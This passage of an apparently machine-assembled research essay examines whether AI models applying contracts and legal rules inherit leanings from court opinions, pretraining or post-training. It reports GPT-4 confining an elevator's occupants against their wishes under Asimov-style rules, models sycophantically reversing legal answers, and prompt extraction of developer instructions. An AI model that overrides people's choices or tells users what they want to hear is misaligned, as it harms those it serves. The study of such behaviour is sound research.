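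It is reasonable to assume that models are trained on much the same law, but this is almost impossible to check. Xu and colleagues note that the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude disclose hardly anything about their training data, including its size. One developer may have licensed treatises that another lacks, or repeated court opinions several times during pretraining while a rival filtered most of them out. Curl and colleagues make a similar complaint about post-training, where outsiders cannot independently verify what developers say about the values they build into their models unless they can trick a model into disclosing its instructions.

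Developers also choose the training text, so a leaning traced to the developer may still come from the text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes this point about models from different regions. A developer's location affects which texts it collects, which languages it supports and how it moderates answers, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences. YandexGPT, for example, may reflect Russian texts more strongly because it supports only Russian and English.

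### Verdicts before and after instruction tuning

Open models allow a more direct test of post-training, because researchers can question the same model before and after it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers "accessories" in the car, and an accident damages a GPS unit. The models had to say whether ordinary speakers of English would understand the policy to cover the loss. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each model accepted before and after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests.

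| Model | Accepted before tuning | Accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

A majority of the people who judged the same claims would have accepted 84 of them. Tuning made Gemma far more likely to accept policyholders' claims and made the 8-billion-parameter Llama reject every claim. Even among the four Llama models, all developed by Meta, tuning did not consistently shift the results in one direction.

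These shifts are large, but they may have little to do with sympathy for policyholders. Tuning may have mainly changed how readily a model answers yes. Purushothama and colleagues asked each question in nine forms, including some where "no" meant that the policy covered the loss. Of 2,070 combinations of model and claim, only 9 produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, rather than covered, moved the share of claims it accepted by 44 percentage points before tuning and 46 after.

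Tuning also brought most of these models closer to ordinary readers. With the wording that suited each model best, Llama 70B's answers accounted for 25% of the variation in people's answers before tuning and 52% after. The figure rose from 4% to 20% for Llama 8B but fell from 10% to 6% for Gemma. This is some evidence against Curl and colleagues' argument that post-training takes models further from ordinary usage. However, a model that has only been pretrained is at a disadvantage in any test that asks questions, because it continues text instead of answering it.

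The models in this comparison are small or old, and most had only light post-training. The comparison therefore shows that post-training can reverse a model's legal verdict, but not how much post-training affects the verdicts of today's leading models.

Language models can learn to recognize unfairness and make other moral distinctions during pretraining, though this need not affect their rulings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' activations for five kinds of moral concern, including fairness. After pretraining, each kind already had its own direction in the activations, and post-training strengthened or weakened only some of them.

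### Adding slanted text to an existing model

To show that text causes a leaning, researchers have to change the text a model is trained on. Training large models from scratch on different mixes of documents would have been ideal but was too expensive, so Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was news that the Chinese government had scripted. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date. The third was a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same kind of standard post-training in English.

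All three sets made the model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, the version trained on unscripted news answered that it is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered no.

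The experiment used matched news to separate slant from subject matter. Any articles about Chinese politics might have changed the answers somewhat, but the scripted ones changed them more than other articles about the same events. The effect also survived post-training, so the suggestion that post-training would erase whatever a model absorbed from court opinions may be wrong. The finding is also relevant to current models, because Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

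There are two reasons to expect court opinions to have a weaker effect than scripted news. First, scripted news is open about its view of the government, whereas a judge who favors small suppliers may write only about a legal doctrine such as waiver. Second, the Chinese articles came last in pretraining and in a language the model had little proficiency in, so other text did less to offset their effect than the trillions of tokens of other English text would for an English court opinion. Experiments in which models picked up traits from number sequences and paraphrases suggest that a slant need not be explicit to be absorbed, but the effect was strongest when one copy of a model learned from another.

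Researchers have trained small models on different amounts of legal text. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compares several versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. One version was trained without legal text, another continued training for a million steps on 3,446,187 American court decisions, and another learned from case law alone. The study examines how the models process legal language and does not test whether they favor anyone. Researchers could test this by giving such models pairs of disputes that differ only in the supplier's size and asking them to fill in the missing ruling.

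### Matched models

A conclusive experiment would require pretraining matched models. In the simplest version, two models have the same design, starting parameters and post-training, but one is pretrained on a corpus that includes case law and the other on the same corpus with the case law replaced by an equal amount of other text. If both models favor small suppliers to the same degree, the case law did not cause the leaning.

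A difference between the copies would be harder to interpret. A model trained without case law might not have learned that a buyer can waive a deadline, and might base its answer on general ideas of fairness instead. Its answers could then appear more sympathetic than the other copy's only because it had learned less law.

A better design changes who wins by changing the description of the supplier in each opinion, while leaving the reasons and ruling alone. Reversing the ruling would not work, because the stated reasons would then support the opposite result, and the model might learn that reasons and rulings are unrelated.

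In the late-notice example, courts excused 350 of 500 small suppliers and 100 of 500 large ones. The researcher would change the supplier from small to large in 125 opinions that excused it, and from large to small in 125 that did not. In the resulting set, courts would excuse 225 of 500 suppliers in each group. Only a quarter of the opinions would change, and the legal argument in each would still lead to the same result.

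One copy of the model would learn from the original opinions and the other from these balanced ones. For each copy, the researcher would then measure

gap = share of small suppliers excused − share of large suppliers excused

in new disputes where the law does not clearly favor either side. The effect of the opinions is the gap in the first copy minus the gap in the second. If the models simply reproduced the courts' record, it would be 50 percentage points. Measuring both copies before and after post-training would help to separate the other possible sources.

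| Result | Likely source of the leaning |
|---|---|
| A gap only in the copy trained on the original opinions | Court opinions |
| The same gap in both copies, already present after pretraining | Other text |
| The same gap in both copies, but only after post-training | Post-training |
| A gap only with the original opinions, which disappears after post-training | Court opinions, with post-training suppressing it |

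Several sources could contribute at once, and the subtraction would show how much of the gap came from the opinions. The researcher should repeat the post-training with different rewards, since rewarding strict instruction-following and rewarding warmth could lead to opposite conclusions. Each version would also need several training runs with different random starting parameters, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

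Editing the cases would be the hardest part. Changing "a family firm" to "a national distributor" is not enough if a later page still describes the owner driving the delivery van, and any remaining clue would make the two corpora more alike. News stories and law-firm newsletters may also report the original cases, so the researcher would have to find and edit those too. Fictional disputes would be easier to control, but they would only show what a model can absorb, not what it has absorbed from real courts.

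Parts of this test are already practical. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each to learn how different mixes of web text affect performance. Models that small would struggle to decide a contract dispute, but a researcher could give them an unfinished opinion and compare the probabilities they assign to "excused" and "refused". Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters on their open corpus and released the text and code, so another team could repeat the training with edited opinions. If neither size showed a gap, larger models might still have one, because they can learn weaker patterns. Only the companies that train those larger models could run this test on their own corpora.

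## What a legal text specifies when a model's training fills the gaps

Nobody has run the matched-model test on a leading model, but companies already give their models contracts, policies and law-like documents to follow. Whether such a text brings the training corpus with it depends on a short argument:

1. A legal text leaves some cases open.
2. A model decides the open cases from dispositions it acquired in training.
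3. Those dispositions include extra-legal factors.
4. Therefore, anyone who specifies a model's behavior by a legal text also specifies it by the training corpus.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because a disposition may come from post-training and owe little to the corpus.

### Cases the text leaves open

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a strict lockdown against a deadly virus asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it released them, reasoning that holding them any longer would do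 more harm than good. Asimov's laws give no way to weigh confinement against infection, so the model had to supply its own.

He and colleagues then tested real rules by asking five open models whether the replies in 1,000 chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two principles, including one that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality".

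Those figures probably overstate how much a well-drafted text leaves open. Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing the better of two replies, and He et al. turned them into requirements that every reply must meet. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula neither recognizes nor denies a right to equality, so the models may have disagreed mostly about whether a reply that doesn't address the right breaks the rule. A court would normally decide first whether the rule applied. He et al. point out that training methods based on constitutions lack this step.

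The masked-contract experiments suggest that a contract can settle more than its clauses state, since models often recovered a missing term from the rest of the deal. But they did much worse on unusual terms, and a standard such as "good faith" is deliberately left open. The first premise is therefore sound, but it applies to fewer cases than the number of missing clauses suggests.

### Corpus, post-training and prompt

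The second premise is nearly true by construction, because a model has little to go on besides its training and its prompt. It is harder to determine how much the corpus, post-training and the prompt each contribute.

Two versions of the same model can give opposite readings of the same contract. In a Florida divorce, the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage from the wedding to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to an OpenAI model, which gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first" as the next word. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein then repeated the query in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), under otherwise identical conditions, with a newer version of the model. That version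 gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

The clause and the prompt were the same both times, so the difference came from how OpenAI had built and trained the two versions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training corpus or the post-training caused it. Both models are several generations old, and current ones may well be more consistent.

In other cases, the prompt affects the answer more than the choice of model does. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the constitutional questions in two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. The two models gave very similar answers, but the answers changed with the framing. Both models also reversed their answers in every case when given a standard counterargument. Coan and Surden connect this with sycophancy,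 the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

The three influences can also affect each other. In Constitutional AI, the method for which Anthropic wrote Claude's principles, a model criticizes and revises draft replies using a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two replies fits a principle better, and those judgments help train the final model. One model's reading of a vague principle, which may come from its corpus, then becomes part of another model's post-training.

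Language models differ in how broadly they read the same rule. He et al. compared each model's ordinary judgments with those it gave when told to read a rule broadly, according to its purpose, or narrowly, according to its wording. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but to different degrees, and most preferred the narrow reading for a few rules. The researchers infer that the same constitution could produce systems that behave differently if a developer started from a different base model. This is still a prediction, since they did not train such systems.

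The evidence supports the view that the corpus, post-training and prompt together determine how a model resolves open cases, in proportions that vary with the question and that outsiders usually cannot measure. It does not support the stronger claim that the corpus alone determines the outcome.

### Formalism as a choice

The premise that models absorb extra-legal factors from legal texts has the weakest support. Sympathy did not sway the leading models when the law was clear. In other studies, the prison terms and damages that models gave shifted with a party's identity or prestige, but nobody has traced those shifts to legal text.

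Even if models do not absorb extra-legal factors from legal texts, a drafter still gets behavior that the text does not specify. Suppose a model has learned only the stated reasons in opinions and applies every rule as written. Two buyers might sign the same ten-day notice clause, one because it wants the deadline enforced every time and the other because the clause was in a template. The second buyer ordinarily overlooks a delay of a day or two. A purchasing agent built on this model would always enforce the deadline, a policy the second buyer never chose, and nothing in the contract shows which buyer the agent is working for.

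Coan and Surden describe a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another, such as the choice of model or the wording of the prompt. They worry that the confident, neutral tone of a model's legal analysis will keep judges from noticing this. Formalism is especially easy to miss because it doesn't look like a choice.

A drafter cannot safely assume that a model will read a text formalistically, either. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent closely, but the models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules by their purpose. The tasks were very different, and the second result may be partly because the principles fit the conversations awkwardly.

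### "Act in good faith" in two models

An invented example shows how training can fill in a standard. A buyer tells its purchasing agent to apply the ten-day notice clause and to "act in good faith" towards suppliers. One hundred suppliers give notice three days late. Half are small firms and half are large. In half of each group, the buyer's staff had let an earlier late notice pass without comment.

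Model A's training has led it to treat good faith as consistency, so it will not enforce a deadline that the buyer has previously ignored. Model B's has led it to treat good faith mainly as concern for the weaker party.

| Suppliers who gave late notice | Excused by Model A | Excused by Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 small, earlier lateness ignored | 25 | 22 |
| 25 small, no earlier lateness | 0 | 18 |
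| 25 large, earlier lateness ignored | 25 | 9 |
| 25 large, no earlier lateness | 0 | 1 |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 |

The buyer's single instruction could have produced either policy. If the buyer checked only how many claims its agent excused, the two models would look the same. Model A's interpretation fits the definition of good faith in American sales law fairly well. That definition gives no weight to a supplier's size as such, so Model B is acting on an extra-legal factor.

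The suppliers would receive the same rulings whether Model B learned this from judicial opinions, other text or post-training. The source still matters to anyone who wants to correct the model, because its post-training is easier to change than its pretraining corpus. Adding an instruction could change the results in both columns, perhaps in opposite directions, as happened when Rizner and Krzus told models to act as the client's attorney.

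The example also suggests a reason to let training fill the gaps. A model with no information about how merchants behave could not act in good faith, because the phrase alone does not specify what to do. Nay proposes fiduciary duty as a legal model for AI systems. Someone who provides a service, such as managing investments, owes this duty to a client with less information or control. No contract could list everything that loyalty to a client requires, so a fiduciary needs a lot of background knowledge.

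Some judges value this background for the same reason. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted chatbots about the word "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Purushothama and colleagues report that he thought models could show how ordinary people use words because their training data ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads.

This defense is right that a standard needs some background to be usable, but that does not justify using all of it. The same training, often on the same documents, teaches a model both what merchants normally do and whom people feel sorry for. The drafter of a good-faith clause wants it applied in light of merchant practice and not sympathy, but the clause does not distinguish between them.

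### Instability and the missing right answer

Jonathan Choi objects that a model may have no settled reading of a text. Choi took five disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier paper, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that every tested model's answers varied considerably with the wording.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi reported how widely the judgments spread but not how often the verdict changed. They calculated this from Choi's figures for GPT-4.1:

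| Dispute | Paraphrases that reversed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Two steadiest | At most 1.8% and 3.0% |
| One in between | 2% to 9% |
| Two least steady | 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% |

Choi measured the models' confidence in two ways, and Arbel and Hoffman point out that the results sometimes differed sharply. For one dispute, one method implied that at least 28% of paraphrases reversed the verdict, while the other implied that at most 3.5% did. They also criticize Choi for using shortened scenarios and not letting the models reason before answering.

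Their figures are evidence against the claim that models are unreliable in general. They give less reason to rely on a legal text to specify what a model will do, because a drafter depends on the model most in close cases, and in two of these five disputes the verdict was close to a coin toss. A model that changes its verdict with the wording does not apply a consistent policy, whether formalist or sympathetic.

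Instability can also hide a leaning. If a change of wording reverses a share f of verdicts at random, a test that mixes wordings will measure

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2f)

With f at 30%, a model that favors small suppliers by 20 percentage points would appear to favor them by only 8.

Arbel and Hoffman's other reply is that people disagree too. In one part of Choi's study, people and models judged contested questions of ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the three models' answers were about as far from the average human answer (19.7 to 24.1 points) as a typical person's was (21 to 23 points). The comparison is fair for a single decision but less so for thousands, because many judges' deviations partly offset one another and a single model's do not. He et al. add that appeals and precedent limit how far a judge can stray, and that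 AI training has no comparable safeguards.

Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's result and recommend a classifier they built, Arbitrus. It gave the same answer to every paraphrase in a small version of Choi's test. They treat consistency as the defining test of a judge, but a program that excused every small supplier and no large one would also pass that test.

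Grimmelmann and colleagues think that even a perfectly stable method could measure the wrong thing. They compare it to surveying breakfast cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which might give a very consistent answer. They see "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning" against which to check a model. Arbel and Hoffman's masking experiments partly answer this objection, but only for predictions of what parties would have written. Masking cannot show what good faith requires of the purchasing agent, because there is no hidden answer to compare with the model's.

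The lack of a right answer matters less in tests for extra-legal factors, because they only compare rulings on two versions of a case. Someone still has to decide that size should not matter, but a drafter can make that decision and write it down.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that applying a legal term is always partly a value judgment, and that the public's collective usage has no authority to settle it. They warn that a model would replace the judge's decision with people's aggregated judgments, "including whatever biases they harbor" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Against AI Jurisprudence*, 2025). On this view, more accurate models would not help, because even a perfect summary of what people think is not law.

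Their objection applies most directly to courts and public agencies. A private buyer may be generous to small suppliers or strict with everyone without a democratic mandate, so its objection would be that it didn't choose the policy itself.

### Naming the model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties choose the model openly, in a "choice-of-model clause". Their sample clause sends disputes about an omitted or ambiguous term first to a named model, which is applied to the contract under an agreed protocol. Parties already use outside standards in their contracts. Some contracts name the dictionary that defines their terms, and the Supreme Court held in 1893 that the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange formed part of contracts made there.

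Both sides could also run the contract through the model before signing to see how it would fill each gap, then write a term wherever they disliked the result. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the remaining silences would be ambiguous. One party might have accepted the model's prediction, while the other disliked it but kept quiet to save the deal.

New versions of the model are a serious difficulty. Arbel and Hoffman propose that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, as references to technical standards often do. If the Famiglios had signed such a clause, an update could have changed which divorce filing counted. Specifying a version is also a problem because developers retire old models, and the one used in the original Famiglio experiment is no longer available. The parties could avoid both problems by choosing an open model and keeping a copy of its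 parameters.

A clause that names several models gives the parties little extra protection, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. It can also leave the parties without an answer. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority of their models to agree, 8 of 119 contracts received no prediction.

Grimmelmann and colleagues warn that picking one model arbitrarily makes results repeatable but harder to justify as the meaning of the text. Consent is a reasonable justification for two companies with good lawyers, which can agree to be bound by a model as they can by an arbitrator, but a poor one for consumers, who rarely read their contracts. Arbel and Hoffman would also not want courts to use the method on unusual one-off deals, such as a new contractor's first large job, unless the parties had clearly asked for it.

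Anyone who deploys an AI agent under a legal text has chosen a model, whether or not the text names it. Suppliers who deal with the buyer's agent may not know which model it uses. Arbel and Hoffman propose requiring a party that relies on a model's output in litigation to disclose the model, version, prompt, settings and access to outside tools, so that the other side can run its own query. If the buyer disclosed the same details about its agent, suppliers could test it for favoritism.

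### What a drafter can do

There is some experimental evidence that naming a method of interpretation in the prompt can reduce disagreement between models. He et al. took the five rules on which their five models disagreed most and tested 12 methods adapted from legal practice on 5,000 conversations, using entropy to measure disagreement. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the prompt named no method. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that replies should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

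Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. He and colleagues used a language model to propose revisions to five other rules and kept the revisions that produced the least disagreement.

| What the original rule required | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
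| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first revision replaced an instruction to "discourage and oppose" torture with one not to "promote or condone" it. A reply about gardening plainly satisfies the new rule, which leaves little to disagree about. But the new rule also requires less, because a model may now discuss torture without condemning it. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning, and He and colleagues accept that the procedure does not guarantee what the drafter intended.

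These scores also came from a single model that followed 12 different methods in turn, so they show that the new wording left that model less room for interpretation, but not that models with different training would agree on it. Even if those models did agree, they could do so because they share a leaning. For example, five models that all excused small suppliers and refused large ones would show zero disagreement.

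A drafter can exclude a factor by name, such as by telling the agent to ignore the supplier's size, but only if the drafter thinks of that factor. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. Katz and Zamir switched models between law and justice with one sentence, which is encouraging. But instructions to deliberate carefully did not reliably stop the order of evidence from affecting GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in the Polish criminal cases. Model B might also follow the instruction and still favor suppliers who say a refusal would put them out of business, most of whom would be small.

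Testing can find such a leaning without explaining it. The drafter would vary the supplier's size in otherwise identical claims, use the same paraphrases for both versions, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Testing has the best evidence of the remedies, since similar comparisons have already found effects that the models' stated reasons might not reveal. Like an exclusion, it covers only the factors that somebody thought of.

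Documenting the training corpus would help researchers more than it would help drafters. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy objects to relying on a "black box computer" that learned from an undisclosed database and was then further trained by a small group of people. Disclosure would answer part of that complaint and make matched-model experiments easier, but the buyer still could not use the corpus to predict how its agent will read "good faith". Researchers have full access to the corpus behind the OLMo models, yet they cannot say with confidence which documents shaped OLMo's responses on Supreme Court cases.

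The last option is to write reasons into the text. Legislatures and agencies leave records of why they adopted a rule, and courts use those records, though judges disagree about how much weight to give them. He et al. note that AI constitutions have no such history. The buyer could add a sentence explaining that it set the ten-day deadline so that it can check a supplier's costs while the evidence is fresh. The agent would then have a reason to excuse any supplier, large or small, whose costs were still easy to check.

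He and colleagues did not test this, and it could backfire. The Chinese judges in Liu and Li's experiments used legal techniques to defend results they had reached on other grounds, and a model might likewise cite the deadline's purpose mainly when the supplier was small. The buyer could check by giving its agent the same hundred claims with and without the added sentence, and counting how often it excuses small and large suppliers.
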